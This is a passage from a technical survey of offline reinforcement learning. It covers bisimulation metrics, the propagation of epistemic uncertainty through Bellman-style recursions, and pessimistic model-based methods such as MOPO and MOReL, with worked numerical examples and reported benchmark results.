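The smaller distance is better for estimating values but worse for recognising danger. The tyre scene is close to the clear road only because the policy brakes, which requires telling the two scenes apart. If braking did not reduce the reward, the distance would be 0, and an encoder trained to match it could map both scenes to the same point even though they require different actions. Castro accepts that a worst-case comparison may be desirable when the aim is to guarantee safe behaviour.

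To handle large state spaces, he trains a network that takes two states and outputs their distance. The training target is the difference in reward plus γ times the network's current estimate of the distance between the two next states. This target works when transitions are deterministic, because the Wasserstein distance between two outcomes that are certain is the distance between the outcomes themselves.

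Deep Bisimulation for Control, the method from Zhang and colleagues, builds the metric into the feature map h of the policy. For pairs of states in a training batch, it minimises

( ‖h(sᵢ) − h(sⱼ)‖₁ − |rᵢ − rⱼ| − γW₂(P̂ᵢ, P̂ⱼ) )²,

where P̂ᵢ and P̂ⱼ are a learned model's predictions of the next feature vectors. The predictions are Gaussian, and W₂, a variant of the Wasserstein distance, has a simple formula for Gaussians based on their means and covariances. Policy, encoder and dynamics model learn in turn, so the metric follows the policy as it improves. Zhang and colleagues put natural videos behind simulated robots and found the method substantially more robust to them than methods that reconstruct or contrast images. In a simulated highway task, the features learned to ignore clouds, weather and the time of day.

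*Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, 2021) notes that this method departs from the original theory in three ways. It uses one distance between features and a different one inside W₂, it uses W₂ instead of W₁, and it uses learned dynamics instead of the true ones. With these changes, the method does not meet the conditions of earlier proofs that a unique metric exists.

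*MICo* (2021) introduces a distance that an agent can learn from samples at scale. The distance compares independently drawn next states, which avoids having to find the optimal matching between two distributions. However, it also means that a state can have a nonzero distance to itself. If the car never brakes, two independent continuations from the tyre scene differ with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. Open road and a crash are 10 apart on this scale, so the tyre scene is 0.9 × 0.48 × 10 = 4.32 from an identical copy of itself but only 3.6 from the clear road. If this distance were used directly as a novelty score, it would count chance as unfamiliarity. *MICo* proposes a training loss that makes the self-distances compatible with neural networks, and reports strong results on Atari games when this loss shapes an agent's features.

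### Distance to the logs as a penalty

An offline learner can use such a metric by measuring how far a state-action pair is from the nearest one in its dataset. Dadashi, Rezaeifar and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pseudometric Learning*, do this with a method called PLOFF. (A pseudometric is a distance that can be zero between different points, which is also true of the bisimulation metric.) The distance between two pairs with next states s₁′ and s₂′ satisfies

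d(s₁,a₁; s₂,a₂) = |r₁ − r₂| + γ E[ d(s₁′,a′; s₂′,a′) ],

with a′ drawn uniformly from all actions. Two pairs are therefore close if they give the same reward now and the same random behaviour afterwards would also earn similar rewards. The method works in three steps:

1. Train one network so that distances between its outputs for state-action pairs satisfy the equation, and a second so that distances between states match the average over random actions.
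2. Use the second network to find the nearest logged states for every state in the dataset, so that later searches don't have to go through a million transitions.
3. Train the policy and value function with a bonus of Q(s,a)·exp(−βd), where d is the distance to the closest pair among those neighbours. The bonus shrinks as the action moves away from the data.

Dadashi and colleagues tested it on 24 D4RL datasets. These are average scores, on a scale where 100 is expert level:

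| Method | Locomotion | Hand manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 7.3 | −0.6 |
| Bonus from Euclidean distance | 47.0 | 43.2 |
| Bonus from learned distance | 48.0 | 45.0 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 52.3 | 40.3 |

Staying near the data accounted for nearly all of the improvement, and using the learned metric instead of plain Euclidean distance added one or two points. In hand manipulation, that gain comes entirely from one dataset, expert demonstrations of moving a ball. The states in these tasks are short lists of joint angles and positions, for which Euclidean distance is already sensible. Dadashi and colleagues expect the learned metric to be necessary for images, but these experiments didn't include any. Staying close to the data hurts performance when the data are bad. On logs from a randomly moving simulated cheetah, the version without a bonus scored 28.0 and PLOFF scored 1.7.

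A metric can also leave rewards out and compare predicted next states. In *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021) train an encoder that turns a state-action pair into a code z, and a decoder that predicts the next state from z with mean μ(z) and standard deviation σ(z). Straight-line distance between codes is unreliable because the code space contains sharp jumps. They instead measure the length of a path by how much the decoder's output changes along it, using the matrix

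G(z) = J_μᵀJ_μ + J_σᵀJ_σ,

where J_μ and J_σ contain the derivatives of μ and σ. The distance between two codes is the length of the shortest path. This is a *Riemannian metric*, one in which the length of a small step depends on where it is taken.

The σ term lengthens paths that cross regions without data. Suppose that along a path the predicted position moves by 0.3 while its standard deviation rises steadily from 0.1 to 0.5 and then falls back to 0.1. The path's length is 2 × √(0.15² + 0.4²) = 0.85, compared with 0.3 if σ had stayed constant. In a test on a four-room grid, this distance followed the route through the doorways, unlike the straight-line distance between codes.

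Tennenholtz and Mannor's algorithm, GELATO, subtracts a multiple of the average distance to the nearest logged neighbours from the reward. It earned more than the same algorithm with straight-line distances on eight of nine D4RL datasets, and more than MOPO, which penalises the reward using an ensemble, on seven. Many of the gains are small compared with the variation between training runs. The clearest gain was on medium-quality walking data, where GELATO's average return was 1,269 and MOPO's was 518, with standard deviations of about 550 for both. GELATO did worse on mixed data for a hopping robot, earning 574 against 1,063 for MOPO and 3,907 for plain imitation. Tennenholtz and Mannor report a larger advantage in simulated driving, with only five logged episodes per task.

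GELATO trains several decoders, so it is not strictly a single-model method, and it took about five times as long as using the decoder's variance directly. It also brings back the billboard problem, because the decoder has to predict everything in the next state and G measures changes in that state's raw units, which for camera images would again be pixels.

### When rewards or transitions are missing

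Bisimulation metrics depend on rewards to tell states apart. If the logs contain no crashes and the reward is 1 at every step, all reward differences are zero, and a feature map that sends every image to the same point satisfies the bisimulation equation. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong show that Deep Bisimulation for Control is especially prone to this collapse when rewards are rare, because the encoder learns while the agent is still exploring. The encoder may merge states that differ only in rewards the agent has not yet reached. Dadashi and colleagues saw this effect in a maze with one rewarding cell, where the learned distance hardly separated the cells far from the goal.

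Missing transitions can cause errors even when rewards are informative. Suppose that hitting the tyre now always causes a crash and that the human driver in the logs braked every time. In the PLOFF metric, the true distance between driving on when the road is clear and driving on at the tyre is 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the distance between braking in the two scenes is 0. One step earlier, two approaches with equal rewards, one leading to each scene, should be 0.9 × (9 + 0)/2 = 4.05 apart. But training needs the distance for driving on at the tyre, and the logs contain no example of that, so the network has to extrapolate. If it outputs 0, the two approaches also end up 0 apart, and the error spreads to earlier steps.

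Dadashi and colleagues prove that the learned distances converge when training uses sampled transitions, but the proof assumes that every combination of two state-action pairs keeps appearing, which offline data rarely satisfy. They argue that the distances are unlikely to diverge, because training minimises a positive quantity. This argument doesn't rule out distances that are too small, which are the dangerous error for a novelty score.

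### What the task metric throws away

The car's logs might contain thousands of shadows on the road and no tyres. A metric trained on them correctly learns that dark patches on the asphalt don't affect the reward. When the first tyre appears, the encoder may encode it as another dark patch and place the scene close to the clear road. This becomes more likely the more thoroughly the encoder has learned to ignore irrelevant detail. An encoder that preserved all visual detail would place the tyre scene away from the clear road, but it would also separate scenes that differ only by a new billboard.

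The value bound doesn't help here because it applies to the true metric. Computing the true distance to the tyre scene requires the rewards and transitions that follow from it, which the logs lack. If the car had this data, it could estimate the scene's value directly and would hardly need a novelty score. The learned metric is a good guide to which differences matter for familiar kinds of variation, but for a new kind of object the encoder is extrapolating. Good returns on D4RL don't test this extrapolation, because the new policy runs in the same simulated world that produced the logs.

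Most of the remedies address collapse. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong limit the length of the feature vectors, which can otherwise grow without control. They also add the dynamics model's prediction error to the reward, so that states differ even where the task gives no reward. Finally, they train the features to predict which action led from one state to the next. This preserves information about whatever the agent controls, but may lose information about things it doesn't control, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road in front of a car.

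They also find surprisingly strong results with c_T below γ, which gives distant rewards less weight. In this case, their theorem adds a term to the value bound. With γ = 0.99, c_T = 0.9 and c_R = 1, this term is 180, but no two values can differ by more than 100, so the bound does not support these practical results.

*Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) bases its metric entirely on control, at later time steps as well as the current one. The metric can therefore account for an obstacle that the agent has not yet reached but that will later restrict its movement, provided that the training data contain such obstacles.

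*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) replaces the difference between observed rewards with the difference between predicted rewards. Its proof that distances no longer collapse to zero assumes that the reward model's predictions contain random error. That error would keep states apart whether or not their differences matter for the task. If the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1, two scenes with equal rewards have predicted rewards that differ by 0.11 on average, whether the scenes differ by a billboard or a tyre.

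The minimum action distance is the smallest number of actions that can take the agent from one state to another. *Learning the Minimum Action Distance* (Steccanella, Evans et al., 2025) describes how to learn it from sequences of states alone, without rewards. If the car once got from one state to another in 12 steps, the distance is at most 12. The distance can depend on direction, so it can represent a crash that takes one step to cause and cannot be undone. Because it doesn't use rewards, sparse rewards cannot make it collapse, but it also does not bound differences in value. The crash is one action from the tyre scene, but for a car that keeps driving, the tyre scene has a value of 6.4 and the crash has a value of 0. Noon and dusk on the same road are thousands of actions apart, even though the car should drive the same way at both times.

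A designer can also keep two representations. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) first encodes an image into features that still contain irrelevant detail, then trains a smaller bisimulation space on top of them for planning. The planner could use the smaller space while a gate monitors the fuller one. The gate might then stop for the tyre, but also for billboards. Logs that contain neither object provide no basis for treating them differently, so the distinction has to come from elsewhere, such as simulated collisions or a person who labels objects in the lane as hazards.

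## How does local novelty become uncertainty about long-run return?

Suppose a car has driven the same approach road a thousand times and has always gone straight at the junction. A new policy turns left there, into a street that no log covers. Driving along the approach road is familiar by any local score, but its value under the new policy is very uncertain because the return depends mostly on the new street. Under a policy that goes straight, the same state and action have a well-known value, so uncertainty about return depends on the policy as well as the data.

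Gaussian process temporal-difference learning turns local novelty into uncertainty about long-run return, but it needs a suitable kernel and a matrix of stored states. *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration* (O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues, 2018) achieves a similar effect with a local uncertainty score and a learning rule much like the one used to learn Q-values.

### The uncertainty Bellman equation

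Take a fixed policy π and a posterior distribution over mean rewards and transition probabilities, given the data. Each draw (μ̂, P̂) from the posterior describes one possible environment, with its own value function:

Q̂(s,a) = μ̂(s,a) + γ Σ P̂(s′|s,a) π(a′|s′) Q̂(s′,a′).

The variance of Q̂(s,a) over these draws is the epistemic uncertainty about the return. O'Donoghue and colleagues bound it in three steps:

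1. Uncertainty about the reward is independent of uncertainty about what follows, so the two variances add. Multiplying a quantity by γ multiplies its variance by γ².
2. The sum is an average over next state-action pairs. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so the variance of the sum is at most a weighted average of terms for the individual pairs.
3. Each term contains uncertainty about the probability of reaching a pair and about its value. These are independent, and no value is larger in size than some limit Q_max, which allows the two parts to be separated.

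The result is Var Q̂(s,a) ≤ ν(s,a) + γ² E[Var Q̂(s′,a′)], where the expectation uses the average transition probabilities and the policy. The local uncertainty ν depends only on the current pair:

ν(s,a) = Var μ̂(s,a) + Q_max² Σ Var P̂(s′|s,a) / E P̂(s′|s,a).

Replacing the inequality with an equality gives the **uncertainty Bellman equation**:

u(s,a) = ν(s,a) + γ² E[u(s′,a′)].

Working backwards from the end of the episode, where u is zero, shows that u is everywhere at least as large as the posterior variance of Q. The published theorem has no discounting, and O'Donoghue and colleagues add the factor of γ² when they move to deep networks.

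If the new street has a local variance of 1 and lies three steps ahead, with γ = 0.9 it adds 0.81³, or about 0.53, to the variance on the approach road. The corresponding standard deviation is 0.73. If the policy reaches the street only one time in ten, the street adds 0.053 to the variance.

The theorem assumes that mean rewards are bounded and that no state recurs within an episode, which a designer can ensure by including the step number in the state. *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023) explicitly lists a further assumption, that what the agent learns about transitions from one state gives it no information about transitions from another. This holds for a tabular model but not for a neural network, which is useful because it generalises between states.

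The bound can also be very loose. For a table with standard priors, ν is at most (σ_r² + Q_max²·N)/n, where σ_r² is the reward variance, N is the number of possible next states and n is the visit count. If Q_max = 100 and N = 2, the car needs about 20,000 visits to reduce the bound to 1. In practice, a tuned constant replaces the numerator.

### Adding variances or adding standard deviations

If a plan has 100 undiscounted steps and each reward estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the variances add up to 100 × 0.01 = 1, so the standard deviation of the estimated return is also 1. Adding the standard deviations instead gives 10. For H steps with independent errors of equal size, this overestimates the standard deviation of the return by a factor of √H.

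Agents with exploration bonuses usually add c/√n to each reward, and the value function sums the rewards, so the standard deviations are added together. O'Donoghue and colleagues illustrate the effect with a choice between one noisy reward and a chain of ten smaller ones whose total is equally uncertain. The bonus for the chain is √10 times too large, and the agent would have to try the chain ten times as often as the single reward to make the two bonuses equal. In simulations where the single reward was better, the agent with bonuses took much longer to discover this than an agent that added variances.

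The same arithmetic applies to penalties. If an offline learner subtracts β times the local standard deviation from each reward, the 100-step plan loses 10β. A one-step plan with a standard deviation of 1 loses only β, although its return is just as uncertain. The learner therefore avoids long plans more than their uncertainty justifies. Subtracting the local variance from each reward gives the right total variance, but variance is in squared units, so doubling all the rewards would quadruple the penalty. A more consistent method is to learn u separately and subtract β√u from Q once.

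The standard deviation of 1 assumes that the 100 errors are independent. If they all have the same cause, such as a wrong estimate of the road's grip, they don't cancel, and the correct standard deviation is 10. Even a correlation of 0.1 between every pair of errors raises it from 1 to 3.3. The guarantee for pessimistic value iteration uses the sum of the elliptical scores along the path, which is safe however the errors are correlated. Adding variances instead gives a smaller penalty because it assumes that most errors cancel.

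### The last layer as a source of local variance

In a deep network, O'Donoghue and colleagues treat the last layer as a linear regression on the features φ(s) and keep a separate matrix for each action a. The local term is then

ν(s,a) = β² φ(s)ᵀ (Φ_aᵀΦ_a)⁻¹ φ(s),

where the rows of Φ_a are the features of states in which the agent took action a. This is the square of the elliptical score, scaled by β². If feature collapse merges the new street with a familiar one, the local variance disappears before the recursion begins.

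A second output of the network learns u from the target ν(s,a) + γ²u(s′,a′). Its gradients don't reach the shared layers, so training it doesn't change the estimates of Q. For each action, the agent draws a random number ζ from a standard normal distribution, and it takes the action with the highest Q + βζ√u. These additions slowed training by only about 10%.

O'Donoghue and colleagues tested this on 57 Atari games against DQN, a standard deep Q-learning agent that explores with random actions. They also built a bonus agent, which adds the square root of the same local term to the reward. One version of their method updates u from the next step, and the other from the next 150 steps. Scores are percentages of a human expert's. The third column, calculated from their scores for individual games, leaves out *Atlantis*:

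| Agent | Median | Mean | Mean without *Atlantis* | Games above human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 79.41 | 688.60 | 189 | 21 |
| DQN with bonus | 76.73 | 472.93 | 225 | 24 |
| Uncertainty Bellman equation, one step | 94.54 | 776.40 | 279 | 26 |
| Uncertainty Bellman equation, n steps | 126.41 | 439.88 | 325 | 35 |

The n-step version has the highest median, but its mean is the lowest because it scored 6,890% on *Atlantis*, while DQN and the one-step version both scored about 28,700%. Without that game, the n-step version also has the highest mean, although most of its lead over the one-step version comes from *Berzerk*.

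The bonus agent uses the same local information as the one-step version, so its lower median is some evidence for adding variances. But the bonus agent also took random actions, and its bonuses became part of Q, either of which could have affected its score. Also, each agent's score is its best evaluation during training, averaged over three runs. The scores show that u can guide exploration, but not that it has the right size.

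### Errors that rise and fall together

*Successor Uncertainties* (Janz, Hron and colleagues, 2018) argues that correct variances are not enough for this kind of exploration. The agent draws its random numbers independently at each step, so it may start along a route at one junction and abandon it at the next. Suppose the agent must make L correct choices in a row to reach a reward, and has no reason yet to prefer either action. It then picks the correct action with probability at most 1/2 at each step, and completes the whole sequence with probability at most 2⁻ᴸ. For L = 20, this is at most about one in a million per episode, no better than acting at random. Making the variances larger or smaller doesn't raise this limit.

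Janz and colleagues also prove that exploration by sampling does not need correct variances, because the agent's behaviour depends only on which action has the highest sampled value. Doubling all the sampled values quadruples their variance but changes no decision. A penalty or an upper confidence bound, however, uses the mean and variance at each state-action pair directly, and they agree that propagating uncertainty is desirable for upper confidence bounds.

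Their own method, Successor Uncertainties, keeps track of how errors at different states are related. It models the expected reward as φ(s,a)ᵀw and learns *successor features*, the discounted sum of the features that the policy is expected to encounter:

ψ(s,a) = φ(s,a) + γ E[ψ(s′,a′)].

The value is then ψ(s,a)ᵀw. Bayesian linear regression on the observed rewards gives a covariance matrix Σ for w, so the variance of the value is ψᵀΣψ. This is the squared elliptical score, computed from the expected future features instead of the features of the current state-action pair.

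For example, suppose the approach road has features (1, 0), the new street has features (0, 1), and Σ = diag(0.01, 1). The local variance on the approach road is 0.01. If the new street comes next and ends the episode, ψ = (1, 0.9) and the variance of the approach road's value is 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82. The uncertainty Bellman equation gives the same variance.

The two methods differ when features recur. If the car spends 100 undiscounted steps on stretches of road that all have the features (1,0), it collects 100 rewards, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, whose errors all come from the same unknown weight. Successor Uncertainties gives ψ = (100,0) and a standard deviation of 10 for the return, which is correct under the linear reward model. Adding variances gives a standard deviation of 1, so u is no longer an upper bound. If every stretch had its own feature, both methods would give 1.

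But Successor Uncertainties assigns no uncertainty to the transitions. If the network wrongly predicts that the new street has the features (1,0), the method assigns low uncertainty to the value on the approach road. Janz and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the method underestimate uncertainty.

In a test that required a sequence of correct choices, the uncertainty Bellman equation did no better than random actions, while Successor Uncertainties succeeded on long sequences. Bootstrapped DQN, an ensemble of Q-networks, also succeeded but needed about 25 times as much computation. Successor Uncertainties beat the uncertainty Bellman equation on 43 of 49 Atari games and beat Bootstrapped DQN on 36. These agents also differ in how they learn their features, so the covariance may not account for the whole gain. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, Successor Uncertainties scored 0 and the uncertainty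 Bellman equation scored 499.

### Chance in the bound

Luis and colleagues address a different weakness, which is that the bound is too high when outcomes are random. Suppose the probability that the car reaches a certain street is either 0.7 or 0.6, and the street is worth either 50 or 40, with all four combinations equally likely. The return is 0 if the car doesn't reach the street, so the value at the start is 35, 28, 30 or 24, which has a variance of 15.7.

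The uncertainty Bellman equation gives 43.7, even with Q_max as low as 50. A later version by Zhou and colleagues has a tighter local term, the variance of the expected next value due to uncertainty about the transitions. It gives 5.1 + 0.65 × 25 = 21.3, where 25 is the variance of the street's value and 0.65 is the average probability of reaching it. This is still 36% too high, which matches what Luis and colleagues report for a toy example with the same variances.

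Most of the excess comes from the averaging in the second step of the proof. If the car reaches the street with a known probability p, an error of 5 in the street's value changes the value at the start by 5p. The variance should therefore be 25p², but the recursion gives 25p. The bound counts some of the randomness in the outcome as missing knowledge. A penalty based on it makes the controller too cautious in random environments, where more data would help less than u suggests.

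Luis and colleagues derive a local term that makes the equation exact under the assumptions of independence and no repeated states. The term is the variance of the next state's average value under the average transitions, minus the posterior average of the variance that chance alone would cause. In the example, this term is −0.6, which corrects the recursion's 16.25 to 15.7. The correction is zero when the environment and the policy are both deterministic. *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (2023) gives the same result for Q-values.

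The correction needs samples of entire value functions. In their deep version, Luis and colleagues train an ensemble of dynamics models, a value function for each, and another network for u, so it is no longer a single-model method. They usually set negative local terms to zero, because the assumptions fail in a network and the estimated variance could otherwise become negative. In grid worlds, their method explored more efficiently than that of Zhou and colleagues. In continuous control the gains were smaller, and a policy that maximised the ensemble's average value was a strong competitor.

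### A posterior over all the weights

*Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation* (Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt, 2023) gives every weight in the network its own uncertainty, whereas last-layer methods hold the features fixed. It approximates the posterior by a Gaussian centred on the trained weights. The covariance is the inverse Fisher information divided by the number of observations. The Fisher information measures how strongly the data constrain each weight. The simplest version keeps only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix and estimates it from a running average of squared gradients, which takes one extra gradient computation per update.

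The agent draws one set of weights for a whole episode, so its choices are consistent from step to step. It also draws weights when it computes the target r + γ max Q(s′,a′), which carries uncertainty about the next state's value back to the current state's value. When Schmitt and colleagues used the trained weights for the target instead, exploration became much worse.

The main test was Bsuite, a collection of 468 variants of small tasks. One task, Deep Sea, hides a treasure that only one sequence of moves can reach. A 30 × 30 grid has about 537 million possible sequences. The agent found the treasure in more than 70% of its 10,000 episodes, while DQN failed. Across the suite, the agent matched an ensemble of 20 networks with a twentieth of the parameters.

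The uncertainty is sensitive to the architecture, however. Exploration collapsed when the network used ReLU units instead of leaky ReLUs, which let through a small part of negative inputs. Schmitt and colleagues suspect that the ReLU's zero gradients were the cause. A weight whose gradient is always zero has no Fisher information, so the formula makes it extremely uncertain however much data there is. The researchers also chose the scale of the posterior by testing powers of ten so, as with GP-SARSA, a scale that suits exploration may not suit a penalty.

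### A random value function as a test of coverage

Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, combine random network distillation with value learning. Their method, UVU, works as follows:

1. Create a network g with random weights and never train it. Its inputs are a state, an action and a code z that identifies the policy.
2. For each logged transition, choose the next action a′ from the policy in question and calculate an artificial reward, g(s,a,z) − γg(s′,a′,z).
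3. Train a second network f to predict the return from these artificial rewards, using ordinary temporal-difference learning.
4. Use half the squared difference between f and g as the uncertainty.

The artificial reward is constructed so that g is its exact value function. If the logs cover everything the policy would do, f can recover g and the difference between them disappears. Otherwise, f cannot learn g's predictions for the behavior missing from the logs.

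The difference e = f − g also shows how the uncertainty travels. Once f satisfies its learning rule on a logged pair,

e(s,a) = γ E[e(s′,a′)].

When a state has only one possible next state, its squared error is γ² times the next state's squared error, as in the uncertainty Bellman equation. With γ = 0.9, an error of 1 in the new street gives a squared error of 0.53 on the approach road three steps earlier, where ordinary random network distillation would give almost 0. When transitions are random, the errors are averaged before squaring, so a street that the car reaches with probability p contributes in proportion to p². This avoids the overestimation in the earlier bounds.

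For infinitely wide networks, Zanger and colleagues prove that the expected uncertainty equals the variance of an ensemble of Q-networks with different random starting weights. In practice, they give f and g several output heads and average over them. M heads are as precise as M + 1 separate networks, but share all the hidden layers. With a single head, the standard deviation of the estimate is 1.4 times its mean, so a very uncertain value can look certain by chance. The proof also assumes that the networks don't learn new features, and it doesn't show that the estimate matches the true error.

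Their experiment used logs from an agent that navigates a grid to open a door of a given colour. The logged policy was skilled but always failed in certain configurations, for example when the door was on the north wall. A learner trained on these logs could reject some of the colours at the start of each episode, based on its uncertainty, and then had to open one of the remaining doors. These are the average returns for three maximum grid sizes:

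| How the learner chose what to reject | Size 5 | Size 7 | Size 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 5.50 | 4.58 | 3.39 |
| Random network distillation | 3.94 | 2.66 | 2.25 |
| Random network distillation with priors | 10.41 | 8.12 | 5.64 |
| Ensemble of 3 | 8.69 | 6.61 | 4.64 |
| Ensemble of 15 | 10.50 | 8.49 | 6.09 |
| Ensemble of 35 | 10.58 | 8.75 | 6.53 |
| UVU | 10.54 | 8.73 | 6.72 |

UVU performed about as well as the ensemble of 35. Its return was slightly higher at size 10, but the confidence intervals overlap, so this is not a clear advantage. Plain random network distillation did worse than random rejection, in a task where most combinations of colour and grid appeared in the logs and the problem was what the learned policy would do later. The version with priors, which adds random functions to the novelty signal, did much better, so a local score can work when it is propagated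 well. Rejection depends only on the order of the uncertainties, so the experiment doesn't test whether their magnitudes are right.

### Instability in the recursion

More recent work questions how reliably neural networks can propagate uncertainty at all. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, study value networks that consist of a trainable part and a fixed random part g, as in many modern ensembles. Ordinary temporal-difference learning on such a network is equivalent to training the trainable part with the reward

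r + γg(s′,a′) − g(s,a).

The random terms are unrelated to the task, but they add noise to every target, and this noise spreads from state to state. UVU trains on almost the same random terms, but without the task reward, so they cannot distort its estimate of Q. They can still make f slow or unstable to train.

Diaz-Bone and colleagues separate the signals with three networks. The first learns Q from the task reward alone, the second learns to cancel g on visited state-action pairs, and the third propagates what remains of g. On logged data from a simulated cart and pole, the uncertainty correlated better with the actual error of the value estimate under this separation than under ordinary training.

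For exploration, Diaz-Bone and colleagues' algorithm DEVOTE propagates the absolute size of the remainder, so errors at successive steps can no longer cancel. A remainder of 0.1 at each of 100 undiscounted steps adds up to 10, as when adding standard deviations. In a maze and a simulated running task, this worked better than propagating signed remainders, but they did not compare it with adding variances. They describe the result as an estimate of the novelty within reach, which is sensible to maximise when exploring. Used as a penalty, it would again penalise long plans more than the uncertainty of their return justifies, unless the errors at different steps share a cause.

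## How do offline methods turn unfamiliarity into a penalty or a stop?

An offline learner with a dynamics model can train its policy in simulation, on states and actions that the logs don't contain. The policy can then do better than the behavior recorded in poor logs, but it can also exploit errors in the model by choosing actions whose predicted outcomes are better than the real ones. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) counters this by subtracting a penalty from the simulated reward. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) instead ends the simulation when it reaches an unfamiliar state or action, and assigns a low reward from then on. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a framework that can combine the two approaches.

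### The lower-bound argument

MOPO trains the policy on the reward r(s,a) − λu(s,a), where u(s,a) should be at least as large as the model's error. The proof compares the model's predicted return with the true one. Imagine following the model for the first j steps and reality afterwards. Following the model for one more step changes the distribution of only one next state. Adding up these changes over all steps gives

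predicted return − true return = γ E[ Σ γᵗ G(sₜ,aₜ) ],

where the expectation follows the policy through the model. G(s,a) is the average true value of the next state under the model's probabilities, minus the average under the real ones. If all values lie between 0 and V_max, G is at most V_max times the *total variation distance*, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and reality give to any event. So if u is at least this distance for every state-action pair and λ = γV_max, the penalised return in the model is a lower bound on the true return of every policy.

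Suppose the model predicts that a thrown mug lands in the rack with probability 0.9, but the true probability is 0.2. A mug in the rack is worth 1 and a mug on the floor is worth 0. With γ = 0.9, the predicted return is 0.81 and the true return is 0.18. The total variation distance is 0.7 and λ is 0.9, so the penalty is 0.63, which lowers the predicted return to the true return of 0.18.

Yu and colleagues also prove that the resulting policy does nearly as well as any policy whose simulated path has little model error. Model errors off that path don't affect the guarantee, as with pessimistic value iteration.

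Kidambi and colleagues call a state-action pair known if the learner can guarantee that the total variation distance between the learned and true next-state distributions is at most α, and unknown otherwise. From an unknown pair, the simulation moves to an artificial state called HALT and stays there, with a reward of −κ at every step. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and κ = 1, no real outcome is worse than HALT.

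Errors in the known region still add up. Even if the learner knows the distribution of starting states, the pessimistic return can exceed the true one by up to 2γα/(1−γ)². With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.01, this limit is 198, and no two returns can differ by more than 200. The theorem therefore guarantees almost nothing unless the model's error is well below 1% at every known pair.

### An error estimate without a guarantee

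Both proofs assume a reliable bound on the model's error, but neither practical algorithm has one. MOPO uses five networks, each of which predicts a mean and a standard deviation for the next state, and bases u on the largest predicted standard deviation. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee. The networks learn to predict the standard deviation from the scatter of logged outcomes, so their predictions away from the logged data are extrapolations. MOReL uses the largest distance between the predictions of any two of its four networks, which misses errors that all four share.

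If u is 0.1 instead of 0.7 for flinging the mug, the penalised return for flinging it is 0.72. The model correctly predicts that placing the mug carefully succeeds with probability 0.8. With u = 0.05, the penalised return for placing it is 0.675, so the policy flings the mug.

In simulation, Yu and colleagues could replace the estimate with the model's true error. They tested this on a running cheetah with mixed-quality logs, and on a new task in which the cheetah had to jump although the logs came from policies trained only to run. These are the average returns:

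| Penalty | Running | Jumping |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,409 | −981 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 6,449 | 3,577 |
| Predicted standard deviation | 6,406 | 4,017 |
| True model error | 6,984 | 3,819 |

A penalty was essential on tasks that required leaving the data, but it hardly changed the average return on the others. On the jumping task, penalizing by the true error gave a slightly lower return than penalizing by the estimate u, so a good return is weak evidence that u is accurate.

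### Gaussian process dynamics

Distance-aware models address this gap because they are designed to make u rise away from the data. An early example is Deisenroth and Rasmussen's PILCO (probabilistic inference for learning control). *Statistical Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (d'Aquino Hilt, 2023) describes how PILCO fits a Gaussian process to all the transitions collected so far, then simulates the policy by passing a distribution of states through the model and approximating the result with a Gaussian at each step. PILCO improves the policy by following the gradient of the predicted reward back through the simulation.

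PILCO has no separate penalty, but uncertainty still affects the expected reward. Suppose the reward is 1 if a mug ends up within 1 cm of its slot along the rack, and 0 otherwise. If the predicted position is centred on the slot, raising the standard deviation from 0.5 cm to 3 cm lowers the expected reward from 0.95 to 0.26, so uncertainty acts like a penalty. But if the prediction is centred 3 cm from the slot, the same increase in uncertainty raises the expected reward from almost 0 to 0.16. This can encourage PILCO to try uncertain actions, which is useful because it keeps collecting data and can learn from the results. An offline learner collects no new data, so it would never find out that such an action fails.

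Exact Gaussian processes don't scale to large datasets, so d'Aquino Hilt replaces those in PILCO with a modified version of SNGP, the spectral-normalized model from Liu and colleagues. The original SNGP computes the covariance only in the final training epoch, so the covariance matches the finished features. Adding more random features reduces the overconfidence that van Amersfoort and colleagues criticised, but takes more computation.

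The thesis applies the model to two swing-up tasks, one with a simple pendulum and one with a Furuta pendulum, which hangs from a rotating arm. Both are much smaller than the locomotion tasks in D4RL, so they offer little evidence about whether one distance-aware network can replace an ensemble there.

### Noise that grows with distance

A more direct comparison with ensembles comes from Koprulu, Djeumou and Topcu (2025), in *Neural Stochastic Differential Equations for Uncertainty-Aware, Offline RL*. Their method, NUNO, learns one dynamics model in the form of a stochastic differential equation:

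ds = f(s,a) dt + ( σ(s,a) + h(η(s,a)) ) dW.

The *drift* f is the predictable part of the motion. The rest is the *diffusion*, which scales random noise dW. Its σ represents real randomness, and its η represents distance from the data. h rises with η but levels off, so the simulated noise stays bounded.

Koprulu and colleagues train η to be close to zero and flat at every logged state-action pair, and to curve upwards like a bowl in a small neighbourhood around it. This avoids searching for the nearest logged pair at every simulated step. They argue that these local conditions produce the right behaviour everywhere, but the training loss uses only points near the data, so it doesn't directly determine η far away.

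The formal result covers a simpler version of η, which learns the average distance to the logged pairs. Following its slope downhill leads towards the *convex hull* of the data, which also includes all the points between logged pairs. In the earlier example of mugs at both ends of the table, the hull includes the empty middle. The local conditions are meant to correct this, but the proof doesn't cover them.

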